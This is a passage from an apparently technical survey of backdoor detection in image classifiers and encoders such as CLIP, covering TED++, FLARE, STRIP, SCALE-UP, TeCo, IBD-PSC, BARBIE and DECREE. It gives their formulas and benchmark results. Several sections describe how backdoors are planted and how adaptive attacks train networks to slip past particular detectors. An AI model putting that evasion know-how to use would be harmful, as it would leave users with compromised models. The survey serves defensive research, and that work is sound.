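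Mislabelling clean pictures from the source class worked better, but TED's detection rate fell to 50% only when the network's accuracy on the target class had also fallen to 50%. All of these adaptive tests used MNIST, where clean digits form unusually tidy classes, so it is hard to say how TED would have fared against the same penalties on photographs.

### One detector for every class and every layer

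TED fits a single detector to the ranks of all classes together. Suppose that at some layer, clean speed limit signs always have ranks between 1 and 3, while clean warning signs, which are more varied, have ranks between 1 and 30. A triggered stop sign that the network classifies as a speed limit sign may have a rank of 20 there. That is far outside the normal range for speed limit signs, but the detector can miss it because 20 is unremarkable among clean samples of all classes.

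TED-LaST, from Mo and colleagues, fits a separate detector for each class, which they call label-supervised tracking. It compares an input's ranks only with those of clean samples that share the input's predicted label, so variation within one class no longer hides an anomaly in a more uniform class.

The other change concerns the layers. TED treats them all alike, although a high rank is weak evidence at a layer where clean samples of different classes are still mixed together. TED-LaST sets the weights by modularity, a measure from network science of how cleanly a graph divides into groups. If the defender links each clean sample to its nearest neighbours at a layer, the modularity of the classes is

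Q = Σ_c [ E_c/E − (D_c/2E)² ]

where E is the number of links, E_c is the number with both ends in class c, and D_c is the number of link ends in class c. The first term is the share of links that stay within the class, and the second is the share that would do so if the links ignored class. With ten equal classes, Q is 0.9 if every link stays within a class and 0 if the links ignore class. A layer with a high Q is one where having the wrong neighbours means something.

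TED-LaST also accumulates evidence from layer to layer in what Mo and colleagues call a cumulative topological distance. In terms of TED's ranks, a weighted total of this kind has the form

D(x) = w₁K₁(x) + w₂K₂(x) + … + w_N K_N(x)

where w_l is the weight of layer *l*.

Adding up an input's ranks across layers can expose a backdoor that no single layer reveals. Suppose the trigger raises the rank by one standard deviation at each of ten equally weighted layers. If the layers varied independently, the total would be √10, or about 3.2, standard deviations above normal. Neighbouring layers have similar embeddings, so the real gain is smaller, but the total can still reveal a small distortion that an attacker has spread across the network.

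Following an input through every layer requires more clean data. Mo and colleagues used 200 clean samples per class, which comes to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and would be 8,600 for the 43 classes of German traffic signs. Many defenders have far less clean data than that.

### When the right neighbours are too far away

More clean data and better weights can't help if the trigger leaves the ranks unchanged, and there is a simple way for that to happen. Suppose that at some layer a triggered input already has the right nearest neighbours, and the trigger also adds a shift s at right angles to every line between the input and a reference sample. For an unshifted embedding z and any reference embedding v, the new squared distance is

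‖z + s − v‖² = ‖z − v‖² + ‖s‖²

The shift adds the same amount to every squared distance, so the distances keep the same order and the rank doesn't change, however long the shift is.

Suppose that, in two dimensions, clean speed limit signs lie within 2 units of (10, 0) and clean stop signs lie close to (0, 0). A triggered stop sign lands at (10, 30), about 30 units from the speed limit signs and 31.6 from the stop signs. Its nearest neighbour is a speed limit sign, so TED gives it rank 1, even though it is far from both groups.

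TED discards distances because they can't be compared between layers. They can still be compared within a layer, though, and that comparison would have been enough here.

Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TED++* that this happens in practice. They traced clean and triggered CIFAR-10 images through a ResNet-18 backdoored with the Trojan attack, which uses a trigger designed to activate chosen neurons. The triggered embeddings started among the clean ones, left the clean region in the middle layers and returned to it near the end. In one of those middle layers, most of the triggered embeddings were outside the clean region but still had the best possible rank.

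Their evidence for this path comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances. Le and colleagues also blame distance concentration, since nearest-neighbour ranks are less informative when all the reference inputs are almost equally far away. In the 512-coordinate example, random variation of about one unit can decide which of 50 reference inputs is nearest.

### Adding a local radius

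TED++ keeps TED's ranks but adds a limit on distance. At each layer, it estimates how far apart neighbouring clean samples usually are. An input farther than that from the nearest reference sample of its predicted class gets the worst possible rank.

Let h_l(x) be the embedding of x at layer *l*, V the whole reference set, and v* the nearest reference sample of the predicted class. The new rank is

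R_l(x) = |V| if ‖h_l(x) − h_l(v*)‖ > τ_l, and K_l(x) otherwise

where |V| is the number of reference samples and τ_l is the radius. The triggered sign at (10, 30) is about 30 units from its nearest speed limit sign. With a radius of, say, 4 units, its rank changes from 1 to the worst value.

To find the radius, TED++ takes the ⌈βm⌉ reference samples nearest to x within each class, where β is usually 0.5 and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The radius is the largest distance between any two samples in the same one of these groups:

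τ_l = max over classes c of max ‖h_l(v) − h_l(v′)‖

With five clean samples per class, each group contains three. Taking the maximum over classes lets the most spread-out class set the radius for all of them, which makes the test lenient towards inputs assigned to compact classes.

This formula fails with two samples per class. Each group then has one member, so the radius is 0 and every input gets the worst rank at every layer. TED++ worked with two samples in the experiments, so it presumably used another version that Le and colleagues describe, in which the radius is the largest distance from v* to its own ⌈βm⌉ nearest neighbours.

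The last step is again principal component analysis. If the columns of U are the main directions in which the rank sequences of clean samples vary, the score of an input is

e(x) = ‖R(x) − UUᵀR(x)‖²

The defender scores each input by the part of its sequence that the usual patterns can't reproduce. Inputs are flagged if their score passes a threshold set on the clean reference samples.

The radius catches shifts that are long compared with the distances between clean samples. It would help little in the 512-coordinate example, where a clean input's nearest neighbours are already about 30 units away and the trigger adds only 0.4 to that distance. TED++ would need the shift to be longer at some other layer.

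### Results with five clean samples per class

Le and colleagues compared TED and TED++ on nine attacks, giving each detector five clean images per class. These are the AUROC figures for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Blend | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| WaNet | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Trojan | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Input-aware | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| TaCT | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| SSDT | 0.92 | 1.00 |
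| Adaptive-Patch | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.97 |

TED++ did much better than TED on Trojan, TaCT and Adaptive-Blend, where TED wasn't far above chance. TED did better on Blend and WaNet, probably because TED++ estimated a radius from only three neighbours, which is unreliable and sometimes gives clean inputs the worst rank. With 20 clean images per class, TED++ was ahead on all nine attacks, averaging 0.99 to TED's 0.87. On German traffic signs with five images per class, TED++ averaged 0.96 and TED 0.91, though TED was ahead on BadNets and SSDT.

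The smaller differences may be due to chance. Before rounding, every CIFAR-10 figure for the two detectors is a multiple of 1/2,500, which is what a test on 50 triggered and 50 clean images would produce. With so few images, the standard error is about 0.03 for an AUROC of 0.92 and about 0.06 for one of 0.62. The gap on WaNet could easily be chance, but the gap on Adaptive-Blend is too large to be easily explained that way.

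TED's AUROC on WaNet was 0.87 with 20 clean reference images per class, 0.76 with ten, 0.97 with five and 0.92 with two. More clean data shouldn't make a detector worse, so the choice of reference images probably adds further noise.

Both detectors need clean samples of the predicted class, and a defender may have none for some classes. When the predicted class has no samples, TED++ uses the highest-scoring class that does. With four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes missing, its average AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.88, and on Blend it fell to 0.78. If "speed limit" is missing, the next most likely class for a triggered stop sign may be "stop", and the image's ranks for that class could look normal, so TED++ could miss the attack.

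Le and colleagues found that triggered and clean inputs were still separable in most layers under Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, and they take this as evidence against Qi and colleagues' conclusion that latent separability can fail. But the two experiments tested different things. Qi and colleagues looked for poisoned samples in the training data, where these attacks use weakened triggers. TED++ is applied to queries, where the attacker uses the full trigger, which should be easier to detect. Detecting triggered queries at test time doesn't show that a defender could have found the poison before training.

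All nine attacks also predate TED++, so none was designed to evade it. An attacker who controls the training could try to extend Tan and Shokri's penalty from one layer to many. That is harder, because the input still looks like a stop sign and the network has to change its classification at some layer. Mo and colleagues acknowledged in their original TED paper that an attack would succeed if it kept triggered embeddings among clean samples of the target class at every layer. Nobody has shown that TED++ could withstand a serious attempt at this.

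### Cleaning a training set with every layer

FLARE applies the same idea to training data. The defender trains a network on the suspect dataset, uses it to find the poisoned samples and removes them. FLARE needs no clean reference set. It clusters the whole dataset together instead of one class at a time, so an all-to-all attack can't avoid detection by spreading poisoned samples evenly across the classes.

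For each sample, FLARE looks for unusual activations in every channel of every layer. Most modern image networks contain batch normalisation, which keeps a running mean μ and variance σ² for each channel. FLARE uses them to convert each activation *a* into a value based on the normal density,

exp(−(a − μ)²/2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

which is small if the activation is unusually high or unusually low. It keeps only the smallest value in each channel, and so records the most unusual activation there. Joining these values across all layers gives one long vector per sample. A method called UMAP then reduces the vector to fewer dimensions while trying to preserve which samples are neighbours.

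The next step is to split the dataset into two clusters and decide which one is poisoned. FLARE gradually raises the density that a group of samples must have to count as a cluster. If a cluster first appears at density λ_s and breaks into smaller ones at λ_e, its stability is

κ = λ_e − λ_s

FLARE flags the more stable cluster. Poisoned samples share the effects of the trigger, so they should stay together as the required density rises, while the clean samples split into classes such as cats and ships.

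But clean classes can also form their own tight clusters, particularly in the last layers, where the network separates them. FLARE therefore drops the last layers one at a time until the clean samples cluster together. In a test with an attack that uses cover samples, FLARE wrongly flagged 20% of clean samples without this step and none with it.

*FLARE* reports results for 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, including seven all-to-all attacks and seven untargeted ones, which give each poisoned sample a random label. FLARE found at least 95% of the poisoned samples in every all-to-all attack, with a false positive rate below 0.3%. After retraining, the all-to-all version of BadNets succeeded 0.8% of the time. FLARE's weakest result was on untargeted WaNet, where it found 80.5% of the poisoned samples. FLARE took three minutes, in addition to the 23 minutes of training.

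FLARE cannot conclude that a dataset is clean, because it always flags one of the two clusters. On clean data, it flagged only 0.01% of samples in CIFAR-10 but 2.9% in Tiny ImageNet. It can also be sensitive to its settings. The stability threshold that decides when to stop dropping layers worked well between 0.01 and 0.03, but at 0.04 the false positive rate for Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack rose from 0 to 34%.

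The main experiments poisoned 10% of the training data, or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and further tests on five attacks poisoned as little as 2%. FLARE did well throughout that range. Against Adaptive-Patch, it found 92.1% of the poisoned samples with a false positive rate of 1.05%, but again with 10% of the data poisoned. Qi and colleagues found that this attack is already much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images, so a test with 5,000 gives little evidence of whether FLARE could find the 150 that SPECTRE missed.

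## Can a test measure a trigger's influence in place of its distance?

An attacker can train a network so that triggered embeddings lie close to clean ones, but the trigger still has to change the network's decision. Some tests therefore measure how strongly an input or embedding controls the output, not how far it lies from others. For example, a stop sign with a yellow square might have the same neighbours as a real speed limit sign, but the network's output for the two could still change differently when the defender alters the picture or the network.

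### Disturbing the picture

If the yellow square makes a network predict "speed limit" on any picture, it should still do so after the defender blends the stop sign with a photograph of something else. A clean stop sign blended in the same way should leave the network unsure. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this into a sample-level test. It blends each incoming picture with N randomly chosen clean pictures and computes the average entropy of the network's predictions:

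H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i for the nth blend. The entropy of a prediction is 0 when one class has all the probability, and about 3.3 when ten classes are equally likely. STRIP flags inputs with a low H. The formula measures how confident each prediction is, but not whether the predictions agree. A clean picture whose blends the network confidently assigned to ten different classes would also score 0.

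The defender sets the threshold by fitting a normal distribution to the scores of clean pictures. In one CIFAR-10 test, these scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a false positive rate of 1% put the threshold at 0.28. STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered pictures. It also made no errors when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty image covering the whole picture. That trigger is too large for Neural Cleanse, which looks for unusually small masks.

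*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) needs only the model's predicted labels. It makes five copies of a picture, multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at the maximum, and counts how many copies keep the original's predicted label. Pictures with a trigger usually keep their label in more copies than clean pictures do. If the defender has some clean pictures of each class, a second version of the test adjusts for classes that tend to keep their labels even without a trigger.

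Because of the cut-off, a factor of 3 makes every pixel above a third of full brightness as bright as possible, so a white square on a light background disappears. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *IBD-PSC* that brightening hardly changes clean pictures made mostly of black and white pixels, so these pictures keep their labels and look suspicious.

An attacker can also train the network to evade the test. When Guo and colleagues trained a backdoored network to classify brightened pictures containing the trigger by their original content, SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467, slightly worse than chance. Small amounts of random noise then disabled much of the backdoor, and Guo and colleagues suggest using noise as an extra defence. An attacker who expected this could presumably train the network on noisy pictures too.

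TeCo, introduced by Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, applies 15 corruptions, such as added noise, to a picture at five levels of severity. For each corruption, it records the lowest level that changes the model's label, or 6 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 numbers. With only five corruptions, a clean picture might give 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3, for a score of 0.5. A triggered picture might give 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6, for a score of 2.2, because some corruptions destroy the trigger and others leave it working.

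TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.943 over five datasets, two networks for each and seven attacks, with no clean data and no access to the network's internals. But it can need 75 extra predictions for every input. A defender with no data for choosing a threshold also does much worse than expected from the AUROC. With a fixed threshold of 1, accuracy was about 79%. TeCo would miss a trigger that survived every corruption at every level, because all 15 numbers would be 6 and the score would be 0, though STRIP would probably catch it easily.

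Liu and colleagues found that training against TeCo usually damaged the attack. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, one version reduced TeCo's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.67, but the attack success rate fell from 95% to 30%. For another attack, SSBA, the AUROC fell to 0.59, the attack still succeeded 92% of the time, and clean accuracy dropped by only three points. The same version of SSBA failed to evade TeCo on two other datasets, where the AUROC stayed at 0.91.

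### Disturbing the network

IBD-PSC amplifies the network's parameters instead of the picture, because pixel values have a maximum and parameters don't. It does this in the batch normalisation layers, which multiply each channel's normalised activations by a learned factor and add a learned offset. The defender multiplies both the factor and the offset by 1.5 in the last of these layers, then in the last two, and so on, until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a set of 100 clean pictures. Starting from that point, the defender makes five versions of the network, each with one more amplified layer than the one before. IBD-PSC flags an input if the five versions' average confidence in the label the unamplified network gave it is above 0.9.

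Hou and colleagues' main comparison covered seven attacks on each of three datasets, and the AUROC was never below 0.94. They also tested networks they had trained to keep classifying clean pictures correctly under amplification. The AUROC stayed above 0.93 in 11 of these 12 tests and fell to 0.82 in the other. They attribute these results to how the defender chooses which layers to amplify, because the attacker had usually trained the network to withstand amplification of different layers.

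Their explanation for why amplification works also predicts a problem. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that once the activations are large enough, a backdoored network assigns every input to the target class. Clean stop signs then change their label and triggered ones don't, but real speed limit signs wouldn't change theirs either. The false positive rates on CIFAR-10 partly bear this out:

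| Attack | SCALE-UP, target class | SCALE-UP, other classes | IBD-PSC, target class | IBD-PSC, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.7% | 29.0% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Blend | 54.3% | 19.8% | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| ISSBA | 93.9% | 20.7% | 17.2% | 0.6% |
| WaNet | 76.7% | 28.1% | 69.2% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 93.8% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 3.0% |

SCALE-UP rejected most clean pictures of the target class under every attack, and IBD-PSC did so under WaNet. With ten classes, these errors are mostly obscured in an overall false positive rate. IBD-PSC did much better against BadNets than the theorem suggests, because the amplified networks assigned clean pictures of the target class to other classes. Hou and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

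### Why source-specific backdoors are harder to catch

All these tests work best when the trigger determines the output regardless of what else the picture shows. If STRIP blends a triggered stop sign with a warning sign, the blend may no longer look enough like a stop sign to activate a source-specific backdoor, and the prediction then changes as it would for a clean picture.

Gao and colleagues noticed this in their original paper. They trained a backdoor that worked on 98.2% of triggered pictures from seven CIFAR-10 classes, but on only 19.7% and 12.4% of those from two other classes. Triggered and clean pictures still had different distributions of entropy, but a defender would need examples of triggered pictures to use the difference. Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP appears to be ineffective against such backdoors.

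Le and colleagues tested three of these methods alongside TED++, their layer-by-layer detector, on TaCT and on SSDT, which also varies its trigger. These are the AUROC figures:

| Test | TaCT, CIFAR-10 | SSDT, CIFAR-10 | TaCT, traffic signs | SSDT, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

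Only one of the 12 results is far above chance. The same experiments show that these tests can detect a trigger that works on pictures of every class, such as Adaptive-Blend's. Such a trigger tends to survive blending with other pictures, wherever its embedding lies. On CIFAR-10, STRIP, the oldest of these tests, had an AUROC of 0.91 for Adaptive-Blend, compared with 0.62 for TED.

The results of comparisons like these vary widely between research groups. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC was 0.99 in Guo and colleagues' experiments, 0.93 in Hou and colleagues', 0.79 in Liu and colleagues' and 0.64 in Le and colleagues'. For Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, Liu and colleagues measured 0.28 and Le and colleagues measured 0.99. The networks and training settings differed, and Liu and colleagues found that STRIP's results depend on the type of network. A single AUROC from one paper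 is weak evidence that a test will work on someone else's model.

### Mixing two embeddings

BARBIE uses influence to test a whole model. Zhang and colleagues split the network in two near the middle. The first half turns an input into an embedding, and the second half, f_c, turns the embedding into a class. The defender takes an embedding v_b that the second half assigns to class b and gradually mixes in an embedding v_k from class k. The relative competition score is the share of v_k at which the output changes to k:

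RCS(b→k) = smallest β such that f_c((1 − β)v_b + βv_k) = k

A high score means that v_b controls the output until the mixture contains very little of it, while a low score means that a small amount of v_k is enough to control the output instead.

Suppose that the second half is linear and has two classes, "speed limit" and "stop". Let s(v) be the "speed limit" score minus the "stop" score. If the speed limit embedding wins by a margin of a, and the stop embedding wins by a margin of c, then

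s((1 − β)v_b + βv_k) = (1 − β)a − βc

The output changes when this reaches zero, at β = a/(a + c).

| Speed limit margin *a* | Stop margin *c* | Relative competition score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 0.27 |

The formula doesn't use the distance between the two embeddings. An attacker could move a triggered embedding closer to the clean ones along every direction that has no effect on the output, and the score would stay the same. Doubling both margins also leaves the score unchanged, so a network that is equally overconfident about every class won't look suspicious.

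### Why both high and low scores are suspicious

An ordinary trigger has to override whatever else is in the picture, which gives its embedding a large margin and a high score. A trigger that works on only one picture, as in the input-aware attack, has to fail on any other, so its embedding is easily overridden and its score is low. Zhang and colleagues link high scores to a backdoor's effectiveness and low scores to its concealment in their slides for NDSS, the security conference where they presented BARBIE in 2025.

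They first checked this on CIFAR-10 with one clean network and four backdoored ones, using real embeddings. Class 0 was the target class in all four attacks, and class 5 was the source class in the source-specific one. Each figure is an average over the classes mixed in:

| Attack | Class measured | Clean network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 0 (target) | 0.52 | 0.65 |
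| Source-specific patch | 5 (source) | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Input-aware | 0 (target) | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0 (target) | 0.52 | 0.35 |

Zhang and colleagues explain the change under the source-specific attack by saying that the trigger easily overrides embeddings of the source class. This can't explain the whole change, because only one of the nine classes mixed into class 5 is the target class. If that class had a typical score in the clean network, a fall to zero would lower the average only from 0.44 to about 0.39. The rest must come from classes that have nothing to do with the trigger, or from ordinary differences between two trained networks.

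A two-sided test also misses triggered embeddings whose scores fall between its two cutoffs. In the linear example, a triggered embedding with a margin of 4 would score 0.50, the same as a clean one. BARBIE therefore relies on more than one score.

### From embeddings to a verdict

The defender has no pictures, so they must recover embeddings from the network itself. For each class, they use gradient descent to find an embedding that the second half of the network assigns to that class, and this serves as the "ordinary" embedding. For the target class, it may mix the features of real speed limit signs with those of the trigger.

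A second search looks for an "isolated" embedding, which must also make every other class unlikely. It minimises

L(f_c(v), k) − (α/(m − 1)) Σ L(f_c(v), k′)

where L is the classification loss, m is the number of classes, the sum runs over all classes k′ other than k, and α is usually 0.5. Zhang and colleagues expect this to increase the trigger's share of the target class's embedding. On CIFAR-10, it made most of the difference: average detection was 96.8% with isolated embeddings and 41.3% without them. On traffic signs, detection was 98.9% even without them.

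BARBIE then mixes the ordinary embedding of each class into the isolated embedding of every other class. Ten classes give 90 scores. From these it computes several indicators:

- the 90 scores themselves
- two averages for each class, one for its resistance to other classes and one for its power over them
- the difference between those two averages
- seven statistics of all the scores together, such as their mean, standard deviation and skewness

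A ten-class network has 127 indicators. The defender computes them for a group of clean networks and records the lowest and highest value of each as its normal range. A suspect network counts as backdoored if any indicator falls outside its range.

With 127 indicators, a clean network has many chances to fall outside a range. Without correction, BARBIE wrongly flagged between 16% and 22% of clean networks. It therefore widens each range, especially for indicators that vary more among clean networks. The published formula can't be exactly what the software uses, because it multiplies a positive upper limit by a weight that never exceeds 1 on the four main datasets, which would leave the limit unchanged or lower it.

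### How well BARBIE did

Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE on more than 10,000 networks, covering 14 types of attack and four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Imagenette and German traffic signs. For each dataset, they trained 200 clean networks and 200 backdoored ones per attack. They report gains over FreeEagle, an earlier detector that also recovers embeddings without data. The averages below come from their individual results.

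| Type of attack | FreeEagle | BARBIE | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger, any source class | 81.9% | 98.9% | 17.05 |
| Source-specific | 68.2% | 95.9% | 27.72 |
| Different trigger for each picture | 56.8% | 100.0% | 43.17 |
| Clean-label | 88.1% | 99.6% | 11.48 |

BARBIE's false positive rate was 0.3% on traffic signs, 2.3% on MNIST, 3.6% on Imagenette and 3.7% on CIFAR-10. Its weakest results in the main tests were for source-specific backdoors, where the detection rate fell to 84% for a blended trigger on CIFAR-10.

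The main datasets have at most 43 classes. Two further tests used CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. In these tests, BARBIE detected at least 89.7% of the backdoored networks for every attack, and its false positive rate rose to between 5% and 6%. ABS, an older detector, did better on ordinary patch backdoors on CIFAR-100, where it found every backdoored network without a false alarm, while BARBIE found 90.3%. But ABS missed nearly all the source-specific backdoors on both datasets, except for one type on CIFAR-100.

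### The adaptive attacks

Zhang and colleagues report an average detection rate of 99.98% for BARBIE against two adaptive attacks. One, similar to Tan and Shokri's, adds a training penalty that pulls triggered embeddings towards clean embeddings of the target class. The other scatters triggered embeddings to make them harder for BARBIE to recover.

Neither attack targets the relative competition score. The first reduces a distance, which BARBIE doesn't measure, and the second interferes with the search for embeddings. A direct attack would train the network to keep its scores within the clean range. This would be awkward because the attacker would have to repeat or approximate the search that produces the scores during training. It may still be feasible, since the attack on MMBD described earlier also had to counter a search and succeeded, although training was very slow.

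On every dataset, BARBIE detected at least 99.7% of the networks backdoored with the first attack, which is puzzling. If the penalty had made triggered and clean embeddings identical, their margins would have been identical too, and the trigger would have added nothing to the score. The penalty may have left some difference between the embeddings, or the unusual training may have changed the network in other ways that affected the indicators. Testing clean networks trained with a comparable penalty would help separate these explanations. If BARBIE flagged those too, it would be detecting unusual training and not the backdoor itself.

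### The need for clean networks

BARBIE needs no pictures, but it needs clean networks with the same design and training data as the one being tested. The main experiments used 60 per dataset, and false positives rose sharply with fewer. Whoever runs the test therefore needs the training data, or 60 trustworthy networks from people who had it. A platform that hosts many similar models could perhaps collect them, but a company that bought one unusual network probably couldn't. A test like MMBD, which needs neither pictures nor other networks, would suit that company better.

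When 5% or 10% of the supposedly clean networks were backdoored, BARBIE first removed outliers and still detected more than 90% of backdoored networks in most tests, though the rate fell as low as 77%.

Clean networks trained on other data are a weaker substitute. Using clean networks trained on pictures of clothing, BARBIE detected 78.7% of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks on average, but only 43.3% of those with a source-specific photo-filter trigger. Zhang and colleagues also had to change the settings for each pair of datasets, including how many abnormal indicators to tolerate. A defender with only clean networks can check how those settings affect false alarms, but not how many backdoored networks the test misses.

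### Influence on the parameters

A defender who screens training data can measure another kind of influence: how much each sample changed the network during training. An influence function estimates how the parameters θ would shift if a sample z had slightly more weight:

−H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the sample's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses such influences instead of embeddings to look for poisoned samples.

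For the last layer's weights, the gradient is (p − y)f(x)ᵀ, where p contains the predicted probabilities, y is the label and f(x) is the embedding. Two samples with the same embedding and label have the same p, so their last-layer gradients are identical. Any extra evidence to distinguish them must come from earlier layers, where a stop sign with a square still produces different activations from a real speed limit sign. When the embeddings are close but not identical, multiplying by H⁻¹ can also magnify small differences, much as whitening does in SPECTRE.

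Moving from embeddings to influences raised the silhouette score by 122% on average. The clean and poisoned groups could still be close together, since the same increase would raise the 0.09 that Qi and colleagues measured for Adaptive-Patch to only 0.20, below their 0.26 for the ordinary Blend attack. Attack success rates are better evidence. Over eight attacks and three datasets, they averaged 47.2% after defences that used embeddings and 3.8% after defences that used influences.

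## What can be compared when a model has no fixed classes?

Most of the tests described so far need a fixed list of classes, which many widely used models don't have. A self-supervised image encoder learns from unlabelled pictures and outputs only an embedding. An image-text model such as OpenAI's CLIP learns from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. A language model can output any text. The defender of such a model may not know the attacker's target, and can't find it by checking each class in turn.

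### One region in place of one class

To plant a backdoor in an image encoder, an attacker picks a target, such as a photograph of a truck or the caption "a photo of a truck", and trains the encoder to give every picture containing the trigger an embedding close to the target's. Classifiers built on the encoder inherit the backdoor even if their own training data is clean, and will probably classify a ship with the trigger as a truck. The attack also works without a classifier. CLIP can label a picture by choosing the caption whose embedding is closest to the picture's, so it would label the ship with the trigger "a photo of a truck".

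A defender could instead build a classifier on the suspect encoder and test that, but would have to guess which task the attacker had in mind. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, tried this with an encoder whose target was a picture of the digit one. Neural Cleanse gave a score of 2.18 for a classifier of house-number digits, just above its threshold of 2. Classifiers of everyday objects and traffic signs built on the same encoder scored 1.23 and 1.49. Those two classifiers had no class for the digit one, so there was no target class to find.

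The backdoor is much easier to see in the embeddings. Feng and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 CIFAR-10 pictures, which was 0.22 in a clean encoder and 0.24 in a backdoored one. Adding the trigger raised it to 0.29 in the clean encoder and 0.99 in the backdoored one, which gave ships, dogs and aeroplanes nearly the same embedding.

### Searching for a trigger that makes embeddings alike

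DECREE, the detector that Feng and colleagues built on this observation, needs to know neither the trigger nor the target. It adds a candidate trigger to pictures with a mask m and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, and looks for the smallest mask that makes the embeddings of different pictures almost identical:

minimise |m| subject to: average of cos(E(x′ᵢ), E(x′ⱼ)) is above 0.99

Here E is the encoder, and x′ᵢ and x′ⱼ are two pictures with the same candidate trigger. In a clean encoder, only a large mask can make the outputs for unrelated pictures similar, so DECREE divides the size of the mask by the size of the largest possible input and reports a backdoor if the ratio is below 0.1.

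Unlike Neural Cleanse, DECREE has no other classes to compare a mask with, so it needs a fixed threshold that suits encoders of different designs. With such a threshold, it found 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of 111 clean ones, taking 15 to 20 seconds per encoder. All three misses were CLIP encoders whose target was a set of captions. Several captions can describe the same thing, which spreads out the triggered embeddings, but a slightly higher threshold would have caught these encoders. The search also worked with images from outside the encoder's training dataset.

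Feng and colleagues tested DECREE against an attacker who penalised similarity among the triggered embeddings during training. The ratio rose to 0.14, so the encoder passed as clean, but the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They attribute the fall to a conflict between the attacker's aims, since embeddings that are all close to one target should also be close to each other.

That conflict is weaker than it sounds. Suppose every triggered embedding has a cosine similarity of c to the target, and the embeddings otherwise differ at random. In a space with many dimensions, the random parts are nearly at right angles, so two triggered embeddings have a similarity of about c². This is 0.81 when c is 0.9 and 0.49 when c is 0.7, both far below the 0.99 that DECREE looks for. Yet the embeddings these encoders produce for ordinary pictures have an average similarity of only about 0.2,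 so a classifier could still assign all the triggered pictures to the target class.

DECREE also assumes a single fixed trigger that works on every picture, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss triggers that cover the whole picture. Newer attacks, including the one in *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), keep DECREE's ratio within the clean range. Beatrix, which compares how channels fire together, was more than 96% accurate on an older attack but less than 50% accurate on the DSBA attack.

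### Rebuilding the picture from its embedding

An attacker can spread triggered embeddings out or hide them among clean ones, but a picture of a ship with the trigger still gets an embedding that is wrong for a ship. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tests each sample for this mismatch by turning its embedding back into a picture and checking whether it shows the same thing as the original.

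The defender starts with Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator that normally works from a text prompt. They run ordinary pictures through the suspect encoder and fine-tune the generator to recreate each picture from its embedding instead of from text. Most of the generator stays fixed, because it already knows what natural pictures look like. The defender then runs each incoming picture x through the encoder, generates a new picture x̂ from the embedding, and computes

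s(x) = cos(φ(x), φ(x̂))

where φ is a trusted public encoder, DINOv2. A low score means that the two pictures show different things. If the attacker's target is "banana", a triggered ship may come back as a banana or as a meaningless image.

Comparing pixels would work much less well, because an embedding keeps the general content of a picture but loses most of the detail. Reconstructing even a clean picture of a ship gives a different ship in a different position. For a backdoor in CLIP, the AUROC was 0.74 with pixel distance and 0.997 with DINOv2 similarity. Pixel distance also depends heavily on how busy a picture is. Among 150,000 ordinary pictures, simple properties such as contrast and texture explained half of the variation in pixel distance but only 7% of the variation in DINOv2 similarity.

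Chen, Gui and colleagues compared DEFUSE with earlier detectors on seven attacks. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold varies. Guessing would score about 0.5 here. DBCL tests how densely other embeddings surround an input's embedding.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | DECREE | DBCL | DEFUSE |
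|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSLBKD | Data | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| CTRL | Data | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| BLTO | Data | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| CLIP Backdoor | Data | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | Training | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | Training | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| BadCLIP | Training | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to judge whole encoders, not single pictures, so its low scores don't contradict its earlier results. DRUPE is the most relevant attack for distance tests, since it trains triggered embeddings to have the same distribution as clean ones. DEFUSE still detected it fairly well, although DBCL did almost as well.

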